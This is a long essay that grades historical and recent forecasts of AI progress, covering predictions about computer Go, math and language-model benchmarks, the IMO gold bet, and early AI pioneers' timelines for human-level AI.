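The most famous forecast, that it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", came less than nineteen years before Lee Sedol lost. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who liked the game, made it in the 1997 New York Times article. He reasoned that a fairly intelligent beginner could beat every existing program within a few months. This was true, but it gave no indication of how fast the programs were improving. The programmers in the article gave no dates, though it says they hoped the organisers of a $1.4 million prize for beating a human champion, due to expire in 2000, would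 extend it for another century or two.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, was far more optimistic. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he wrote that a world-champion-level machine could be built within ten years, using the brute-force approach that had worked for chess. He acknowledged that all the leading Go programmers belittled this approach, but said chess experts had done the same forty years earlier.

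Hsu showed his working. One standard shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, abandons a move once the program knows that another is better. This cuts the effective number of choices per turn to about its square root. Another shortcut, null-move pruning, lets the opponent move twice in a row and stops searching if the position still looks good. Hsu thought that together they cut the number of choices to about its fourth root. For 12 turns with 200 choices each, this gives:

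- every possibility: 200¹² ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ positions
- alpha-beta pruning: 200⁶ ≈ 6 × 10¹³
- both shortcuts: 200³ = 8 million

That left the problem of scoring. Hsu guessed that working out which stones were alive might take between 1,000 and a million steps for each position, so he needed a computer about a million times as fast as Deep Blue. He thought a single modern chip could be 100 times as fast as Deep Blue, that combining 480 of them would multiply the speed by another 100, and that ten years of better chips would multiply it by 100 again.

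Hsu got the date right. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol about eight and a half years after the article, and beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017, still within the ten years. But AlphaGo used Monte Carlo techniques, which Hsu had dismissed. *The Mystery of Go* (2014), a blog post that reprints part of a magazine article, quotes him saying they "won't play a significant role" in beating the best humans. He had a personal stake, since he was organising a student project at Microsoft to test his ideas. He said only that he "certainly wouldn't bet against" success.

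Hsu deserves some credit for more than the date. His gut feeling was that a trillion positions a second, 5,000 times Deep Blue's speed, would be enough. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, roughly estimate that AlphaGo used 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power against Lee Sedol. The two figures are close partly by luck, because AlphaGo didn't spend that power on the kind of search Hsu had in mind. But he was right that computing power would matter a great deal, and he said so when most Go programmers had reason to doubt it, because faster processors had done little for their programs between about 2000 and 2006.

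Coulom made his forecast in the spring of 2014, after Crazy Stone beat a professional who gave it a four-stone head start. Asked when a machine would win without a head start, he said "maybe ten years", and added that he did not like to make predictions. It took two years. Coulom had helped invent the best method of the day and knew the leading programs as well as anyone, so this is a better example of an insider failing to foresee a breakthrough than either of Yudkowsky's. Unlike Wright and Fermi, he was not part of the group that succeeded.

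A commenter under the same blog post asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The commenter said this approach, which was close to the one AlphaGo used, would be interesting to try but would not match the best existing programs.

Forecasters seem to favor ten years however far off the event is. Hsu recalls that Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would surpass humans at chess within ten years, but it took forty. Hsu and Coulom gave roughly the same number for Go, which computers mastered eight and a half years after Hsu's forecast and two years after Coulom's. This makes Hsu's success less impressive than it would be on its own, though he gave more reasons for his figure than Coulom did.

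### The survey question that was not about AlphaGo

A later forecast was much less mistaken than it looks. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked AI researchers about dozens of tasks in May and June 2016, after Lee Sedol had lost to AlphaGo. The 42 researchers who got the Go question gave a median forecast of 17.6 years.

The researchers were asked when AI would "defeat the best Go players" while "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played", which is harder than what AlphaGo did. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that respondents also read a note saying that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and Lee Sedol about 50,000 in his life. A program would therefore have to win with a two-thousandth of AlphaGo's practice. The median answer put this at about the start of 2034,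 and AlphaGo's victories are not evidence against that forecast.

The survey also counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in under a year, even if nobody had done it. The forecast will therefore be hard to score if no laboratory tries.

### How early was AlphaGo?

Go's ranking system makes progress easy to measure. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu, for a beginner, to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan upwards. One rank is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player gets at the start. Nick Wedd collected public games between people and leading programs, and computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* compares them by treating professional ranks as a third of a stone apart, a 9-dan professional as an amateur 9 dan, and a handicap of n stones as worth n − ½.

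In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found that Go programs had been gaining about one rank a year. Programs gained slightly less than a stone a year in a series of challenge matches that ran until 2000, and the program Zen gained close to one dan a year on a Go server between 2009 and 2013. Grace published this before AlphaGo existed, so nobody picked the trend to fit AlphaGo's results.

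The table applies Wedd's rules to four results and compares them with two straight lines that start from Crazy Stone's win in March 2014. One line rises by one rank a year and the other by 0.65 ranks, the average yearly rate between the results of 1997 and 2014.

| Date | Result | Strength implied | Faster line | Slower line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1997 | Handtalk wins two of three games against 6-dan players with an 11-stone start | about 6 kyu | – | 6 kyu |
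| March 2014 | Crazy Stone beats a 9-dan professional with a 4-stone start | about 5½ dan | 5½ dan | 5½ dan |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, 5–0 | above 6⅔ dan | 7 dan | 6½ dan |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional, 4–1 | 9 dan or more | 7½ dan | 6¾ dan |

The faster line reaches 9 dan in the autumn of 2017 and the slower one in the summer of 2019, so AlphaGo was between one and a half and three and a half years early, not ten. These figures are rough because the starting point comes from a single game, a stone may not be worth the same at every level, and beating Lee Sedol shows only AlphaGo's minimum strength.

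The same method would have worked fairly well in 1997. Handtalk was 14 ranks short of 9 dan. Progress of one rank a year would have closed that gap by the end of 2011, and 0.8 ranks a year by the middle of 2015. The first date is about four years too early, a much smaller error than Hut's, which was more than eighty years too late.

Coulom's ten-year forecast implied that programs would gain the last 3½ ranks at about a third of their recent speed. That assumption had some basis, since progress had been uneven and the record in the challenge matches had once gone three years without improving. Grace also reported that each doubling of computing power added fewer rating points than the one before. Someone who knew the field well had more reasons to expect a slowdown than someone who simply extrapolated the trend, but in this case those reasons were misleading.

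AlphaGo may have been above the trend line because DeepMind used more computing power. Against Fan Hui it ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips, while programs at one event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 246 Elo points in Go. In the Elo rating system, a gap of d points means the stronger side wins 10^(d/400) games for each one it loses.

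AlphaGo had won 494 of 495 games against other programs, including Crazy Stone and Zen, which implies a gap of 400 × log₁₀(494), or about 1,080 Elo points. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 246 points, AlphaGo would have needed roughly 24,000 times its rivals' computing power to gain that lead through hardware alone. Even a thousandfold advantage would explain only about 740 points, so the neural networks probably account for a good part of the jump. This estimate is rough because one more defeat would have lowered the gap by about 120 points, and computing power explains only 49% of the variation in strength among the programs that Thompson and colleagues studied.

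It is hard to say that computers mastered Go without warning. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs took more than thirty years to progress from beginner to superhuman play, which they reached in 2017. Anyone who had plotted that progress in 2014 would have expected a program to beat the best players before the end of the decade.

The last step was much harder to see. DeepMind's program played Fan Hui in private before a handful of spectators, and the company announced the result in January 2016. Google's *AlphaGo*, the company's account of the project, says that until then computers had played only as well as amateurs. For about three months, the public had no way to know that computers had passed that level. This is the situation Yudkowsky describes when he says that timing depends on the best knowledge anywhere. The trend line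 would also have been little help to someone who needed precise notice. In March 2014, it implied that computers would need another three and a half to five and a half years to beat the best players, but they needed only two.

Hsu's forecast is a weaker counterexample to Yudkowsky's argument than its date suggests. To accept it, an observer in 2007 would have had to trust a chess engineer over every leading Go programmer. That observer would have been right, but largely for reasons that the winning program did not test. Relying on the rate of one rank a year did not mean choosing between experts, because anyone could check that rate against published games.

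### AlphaGo as a sign of AGI

Yudkowsky's essay mentions that people once expected computers to master Go shortly before AGI, but doesn't name them. The 1997 New York Times article came close to saying this. It said a computer's victory over a human champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was truly starting to match the real thing, because Go demanded pattern recognition and intuition. In an article that Deccan Herald carried after AlphaGo's victory, the same writer described the 1997 piece as an explanation of why humans would long remain champions.

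Before AlphaGo, not all insiders agreed that mastering Go would be such a sign. Coulom said in 2014 that Go was a spectacular challenge but had nothing to do with making a human intelligence. He was thinking of programs like his own, which won by playing out enormous numbers of random games. AlphaGo's networks had learned something closer to the intuition that the newspaper described, so its success was a better candidate for a sign than Coulom could have expected.

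Yudkowsky took AlphaGo as a sign that existing techniques would go further towards generality than he had expected. He did not think AlphaGo's method would scale up to AGI, and he did not claim to know whether its success meant AGI within ten years. He also lowered his opinion of human learning, because he thought that if evolution had given people an ability that machines would find hard to match, it ought to show in Go.

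One objection to Yudkowsky's inference about human learning is that AlphaGo needed perhaps 2,000 times as much practice as the best players to match their results. In a survey three months after the match, the typical researcher thought it would be more than seventeen years before a computer could do so with the same amount of practice as a human, which suggests that they did not think AlphaGo had matched human learning. Yudkowsky could reply that computers can easily play that many games, and that what matters for AGI is what a system can do, not how many games it took to learn.

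In March 2026, ten years after the Lee Sedol match, AI still could not do the whole range of intellectual work that people can. Anyone who took AlphaGo's win as a sign that AGI in this strict sense would arrive within ten years was wrong. This does not refute Yudkowsky's more modest claim about general techniques, because that claim had no deadline.

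## Short-range forecasts of language models and mathematics, 2017 to 2026

Yudkowsky asked a panel for the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years, and the two panellists who answered were both right. One said that no technique would score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are pronoun puzzles that require common sense. In October 2017 Yudkowsky wrote that this forecast had a year left and that the panellist might be getting nervous. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 scored about 71% in February 2019, around the time the two years ran out, and researchers at the Allen Institute for AI reached 90% later that year.

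The other answer, a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything, was a safer forecast. In January 2026 the American company Figure released a video of its humanoid robot emptying and refilling a dishwasher for about four minutes with nobody controlling it. A company's video of one successful run does not show how often the robot drops a plate, but the period the forecast covered had ended years earlier.

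So the panellists who were willing to answer knew something about the next two years, which is slight evidence against Yudkowsky's suspicion that the panel had no model of progress. But the Winograd forecast would have failed if he had asked about three years, and two hesitant answers are too few to judge a profession by. Since 2021 several groups have collected dated, numerical forecasts of AI, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasters.

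### One day in June 2022

In August 2021 the best AI system could solve 6.9% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark that scores AI systems on a fixed set of questions from school mathematics contests. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist whose group had created it, paid for forecasts of the record score at the end of June in each of the next four years. Between 60 and 70 people on the forecasting site Hypermind expected 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 forecast startlingly high. When his group released MATH, at least one person had told them it was pointless because machines were so far from being able to solve the problems.

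The record on 30 June 2022 was 50.3%, set by Minerva, a model Google published that day. A day earlier the record was about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic.

They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. They expected a record of 57.1%, and it was 67.5%. The results on both benchmarks fell outside the forecasters' 90% probability ranges. But they overestimated progress on a test of whether image recognition can withstand deliberate tampering. The prizes averaged only about $80 a person for each benchmark, so the forecasters may not have tried very hard. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the score would be higher in 2026 than it already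 was in 2022.

The next round of forecasts was much more accurate. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the record in June 2023 was 69.6%. In July 2022, Steinhardt had put the chance of a lower score at 41%, so the result was close to the middle of what he expected. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than he did, and AI experts in a separate tournament also looked better than he had expected.

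Steinhardt explained the improvement by saying that he had formed his low opinion of experts from informal hallway conversations, whereas these experts had written down probabilities and stood to win a little money. Wilbur Wright's fifty-year forecast was also a casual remark, made on a journey home. If Steinhardt is right, such remarks are a poor guide to what the same people would say if they had to think about it.

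One participant commented under Steinhardt's post that they had declined to forecast MMLU because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Another reader replied that prediction markets should welcome inside information, and the participant answered that people who have promised to keep a secret should not reveal it by betting. This is an example of Yudkowsky's point about peak knowledge, because somebody in the tournament knew the answer and the published forecast did not include it.

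### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

That tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and many nearer events. Some were experts in AI or another relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

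| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but they too thought each one less likely than not. The four misses are not independent, because every outcome depended on how fast language models would improve. Anyone who was wrong about that would probably have been wrong about all four.

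This evidence avoids the main weakness of the story about Fermi's ten per cent, which is remembered because the unlikely event happened. The institute chose its 172 questions in advance and scored all 38 that had come due. Across those 38, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups would have done better by always predicting no change, or by always predicting that current trends would continue, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

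The results on climate technology help to explain why the experts did better on AI. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Their optimism about AI may therefore have come from a habit of specialists more than from insight into language models.

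In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who expects AI to develop more gradually, were looking for something concrete to disagree about. In Christiano (2022), *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put an 8% chance on an AI built before the contest winning gold within the time limits at one of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky's estimate was at least 16%.

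They bet only credibility. If two forecasters start with equal weight, the winner should gain in proportion to the probability each gave to what happened:

- gold by 2025: 16/8 = 2, so Yudkowsky's weight doubles relative to Christiano's
- no gold by 2025: 92/84 ≈ 1.1, so Christiano's weight rises by about a tenth

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost. Google DeepMind's system also reached it, scoring 35 out of 42 points. Both systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, which was the hardest under a rule Christiano had set out in advance. He had given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years, and he was right about that.

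Christiano had also written down how he would change his estimates if he lost. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, with somewhat smaller changes if the winning system could not solve the hardest problems. This is unusual and useful because he named a public sign and said how much it would change his estimates before he knew whether it would appear, although he spoke only for himself.

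Neither man had expected gold, and Christiano said he had never worked in the field he was forecasting. One commenter guessed that most people in deep learning would have gone above 16%, while Christiano thought most AI academics would have sided with him. Another commenter, a former silver medallist, thought that a winning machine might use special programs for geometry and equations. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who says the company did not use a narrow method of that kind. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet. The result is therefore harder than Deep Blue's to dismiss as a trick that works only for contests.

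### FrontierMath and Todd's review

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard math problems whose answers a computer can check. Around the beginning of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the best score at the end of that year. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast among 421 people was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. The record was 2% when the survey opened, but OpenAI's model o3 had raised it to 24% before many people answered, so a large part of the rise was already known.

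These forecasters were unusual in that most worked in AI or had studied it, and half expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. They overestimated progress on some measures and underestimated it on others. They expected a record of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but it was 80.9%. On the cybersecurity test Cybench, they expected 62% and the record was 82%. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by December, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Those who expected human-level machines after 2030 forecast the year's results slightly better than those who expected them sooner, though the difference could have been due to chance.

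Other forecasters were much less accurate. In August 2025 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. He predicted that the FrontierMath record would be 32% at the end of 2026. Most of the panel predicted a lower score than that, and lower than AI Digest's readers had expected for the end of 2025. By September 2026 the record was 94%.

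Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, goes through eighteen months of such forecasts, including his own:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath record, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Record on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
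| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The task lengths come from the research group METR, which measures each task by how long it takes a skilled person.

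Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done quite well.

He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new. He also misread low scores. When a benchmark score grows exponentially, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, but it looks negligible. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were better.

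Todd's title is a little too sweeping. AI Digest's readers were about right on the benchmarks, though too high on one. Todd and most other forecasters also expected little effect on economic growth and employment by now, and he says this was correct. His forecast of $225 billion in company revenue for the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Another problem with ranking people on this record is that progress was fast throughout the eighteen months, which favors people who always expect fast progress, whether or not they know anything. Todd also had some reason to welcome the result, because readers had accused him in 2025 of falling for the companies' hype. But the basic comparison is hard to dispute, since the forecasts were on record and the errors were large.

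### The Riemann hypothesis

The biggest error was about research mathematics. A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium problems. An American institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000. By Todd's account, the median answer was about 2054.

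In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the day after the announcement.

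The researchers had expected to wait thirty years but waited less than two. This is the closest modern match to Wilbur Wright's remark, and in several ways it is better evidence. The survey recorded more than a thousand answers at the time, and nobody selected them afterwards for being wrong. But the respondents were experts in AI, not number theory, and few of them can have been working on mathematics at the leading laboratories.

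A median of 2054 does not mean that the researchers ruled out 2026. Suppose one of them thought the chance was the same every year and that there was a 50% chance within thirty years. The chance within the first two years would then be

1 − 0.5^(2/30) ≈ 4.5%

Todd was hardly more hopeful than this imaginary researcher, giving a 7% chance that AI would do it by December 2027. He had not expected FrontierMath scores to rise so quickly, and he had thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original ideas. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such results. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, called that forecast "pure fantasy".

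Dated forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis are scarce, and specialists seem to have published few or none. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) reproduces a post in which Yudkowsky wrote, after the announcement, that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier", without saying which forecasters. AI had solved another Millennium problem only two months before, so their expecting to wait about nine more years suggests poor forecasting. An estimate that was still years away a week before the proof would not suggest this by itself, because an honest forecast of an unpredictable event does not steadily approach the present as the event nears.

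The survey is also the best support so far for the point of Yudkowsky's challenge. In December 2024 a typical AI researcher could have named a Millennium problem as something AI surely would not solve within two years. That answer would have been wrong, though it would have seemed much safer than Winograd schemas.

### People who saw the direction early

Some researchers had published reasons to expect fast progress well before any of these forecasts. In January 2020 a team mostly from OpenAI, led by the physicist Jared Kaplan, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as its makers use more computing power:

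L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the error, C is the computing power used in training, and C₀ is a constant. Using ten times as much computing power multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. The pattern held over a more than millionfold range of computing power, with no sign in the paper that it was about to stop. Four months later OpenAI described GPT-3, a far larger model that continued the trend.

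The paper was right about the direction of progress but wrong about how best to use extra computing power. It advised developers to use most of it to make models bigger. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that training text should grow about as fast as the model, and that the largest models of the day were therefore badly undertrained. The formula also does not predict which tasks a model with a given error can do. Someone who fully accepted the paper in 2021 could have expected better models in 2022, but could not have worked out that the MATH record would jump from 7% to 50%.

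In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at a small nonprofit, published a year-by-year scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. He expected companies to turn large models into chatbots in 2022, with enormous hype in 2023. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the hype followed. His later predictions were less accurate. He thought the excitement would begin to fade in 2024. He also thought AI would match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero was already playing at about that level in 2022. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate political territories, which has not happened on nearly the scale he described.

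Kokotajlo wrote his scenario in 2021, before he joined OpenAI, when he was reading public work such as the papers on scaling. The scenario is evidence that a careful outsider could see the general direction, which Yudkowsky's essay makes sound very difficult. But many other scenarios were circulating at the time, and few people had any reason to choose his over the others.

His next scenario, *AI 2027*, written with several colleagues and published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed. They later raised this to about 75%, a pace at which twelve months of the scenario would take sixteen. *AI 2027* had predicted that the record on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only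 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own forecast, and they disclosed an error in one of the original graphs. Correcting it changes the grade for coding tasks from slightly ahead of schedule to about two thirds of the predicted pace. Todd puts overall progress at 70 to 90% of the predicted pace and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

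### Were the people nearest the work more pessimistic?

The stories of Wright and Fermi suggest that pioneers are at least as doubtful as everyone else. In AI since 2021, the opposite has mostly been true. The public expected the least progress, AI experts expected more than superforecasters, and the heads of the leading companies expected the most.

The exceptions are mostly researchers who knew the field well but were not at the laboratories that made the next advance. Steinhardt, whose group created the MATH benchmark, expected slower progress on it than hired forecasters did. The researchers who gave 2054 for a Millennium problem were also specialists. But specialists do not always underestimate the pace of progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared AI researchers' 2016 forecasts for 32 milestones with what had happened by 2023, and judged them "just right" overall.

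The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. When the institute asked when AI would outperform superforecasters, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. In the summer of 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably drawn level already. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with human scores from 2024. Even if that objection is right, the superforecasters were closer than the other two groups.

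One objection is that company leaders have an incentive to be optimistic, because optimistic forecasts help them raise money and hire staff. They would probably have said much the same if progress had been slow. If so, their optimism told listeners very little, even when it proved right. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, gives this view some support. By August 2026 it had settled five prominent forecasts, marking four as misses and one, gold at the Olympiad, as a hit. Three of the misses came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fourth miss was Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.

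The Ledger and Todd disagree less than they seem to. The Ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which tend to be the most extreme, and it marks a forecast as missed if it comes true a year late. Todd would call the same forecast slightly too optimistic. Which standard is better depends on what the forecast is for. A forecast that is a year early misleads an investor who needs the product this year, but it still gives a government deciding whether to prepare roughly the right decade, and perhaps nearly the right year.

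Commercial motives also cannot explain all the optimism that proved correct. The readers of AI Digest had no company to promote, and neither did the Metaculus crowd that forecast the MATH score well in 2022. Kaplan and several of his co-authors went on to found Anthropic, so they have profited enormously from the trend they described, but they published the measurements a year before that company existed and other laboratories could check them. (OpenAI, where most of them then worked, was already looking for investors.)

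Leaders of AI companies can also see models months before anyone else, like the forecaster who had been shown GPT-4's score. In 2025, an outsider could not tell whether a chief executive was confident because of an unreleased model or because the company needed to raise money. Todd's advice to read "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well over the period he studied, but he derived it from that same period. Hinton's forecast about radiologists was already five years overdue by 2026 and would have needed a much larger correction.

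## AI researchers' forecasts of human-level AI, 1957 to 2026

Unlike Wilbur Wright, the founders of AI were too optimistic. On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that within ten years computers would win the world chess championship, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics admired. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs. Simon wrote the speech with Allen Newell, according to *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

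Chess took forty years instead of the predicted ten, and most psychologists still do not write their theories as programs. Simon and Newell added that machines would handle every kind of problem the human mind does "in a visible future", but gave no date (reprinted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). The mathematician Richard Bellman complained that the predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. Simon and Newell answered the three charges in turn in *Letter to the Editor* (1958).

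### Simon's twenty years and Minsky's generation

Simon's best-known forecast was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who read many early forecasts in the original for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon also wrote that people would keep the jobs where they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as rough manual work and face-to-face service.

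But people can have a comparative advantage in a job even if machines are better at it. If a machine is ten times as good as a person at accounting and twice as good at digging, the person's comparative advantage is in digging. Simon's prediction about who would do which job therefore doesn't weaken his claim about what machines would be able to do by 1980.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1961, aged 33, that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime" (he died in 2016). In 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

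Minsky may never have made the most extreme forecast that people attribute to him. In the Life magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article contains mistakes, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald", and one of the scientists Darrach visited said many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also wrote that several of Minsky's colleagues estimated fifteen years instead, but this claim is no more reliable than the rest of the article.

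I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing, gave ranges with his forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, or until about 1972 to 1989. In 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. His expected wait had grown from 20 years to 24, though the two forecasts describe slightly different machines.

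Other well-informed people were doubtful at the time. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet on what existing computers would eventually do. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field. In 1963 he wrote that the problem of machines getting smarter than people was a long way off. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) reported that AI researchers disagreed "widely and acrimoniously" about what they expected to do.

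The earliest survey Muehlhauser found dates from 1972. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32% expected them in twenty to fifty years, and 42% correctly expected them later than that. The median forecast was around forty years, so the profession as a whole was too optimistic, but much less so than Simon.

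Simon and Minsky were leaders of their field, but anyone who relied on their optimistic forecasts as a warning of AGI would have prepared at least half a century early. Someone in the 1960s could have avoided this mistake by asking more researchers.

### Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Muehlhauser knew of only three forecasts of it published between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. In his 1988 book Mind Children, Moravec estimated that the brain performs ten trillion operations a second and expected a supercomputer to match it before 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed around 2000 but showed nothing like human intelligence.

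The inventor Ray Kurzweil also extrapolated computing power, and has predicted since 1999 that a machine will match human intelligence by 2029. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) reports a similar forecast by Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Legg expected human-level AI between about 2025 and 2028 and was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He also expected computers that perform 10¹⁸ operations a second to be commonplace by 2020. The first such computer entered the official supercomputer ranking in 2022.

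Legg left his forecast unchanged at the end of 2011. He added that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. Nobody had built one by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato, which could caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, came in 2022.

According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg now applies his 2028 date to an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which could also do things like develop new scientific theories, three to six years later. If he meant full AGI in 2009, his date has slipped by a few years.

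Yudkowsky doubted that anyone living before the first flight or the first reactor could have identified a forecaster who had the timing right. Kurzweil and Legg may prove right about when AGI arrives. But in 2009 an outsider had little reason to trust them, because they used much the same method as Moravec, and the supercomputers he predicted had arrived without the intelligence he expected.

### What the surveys asked

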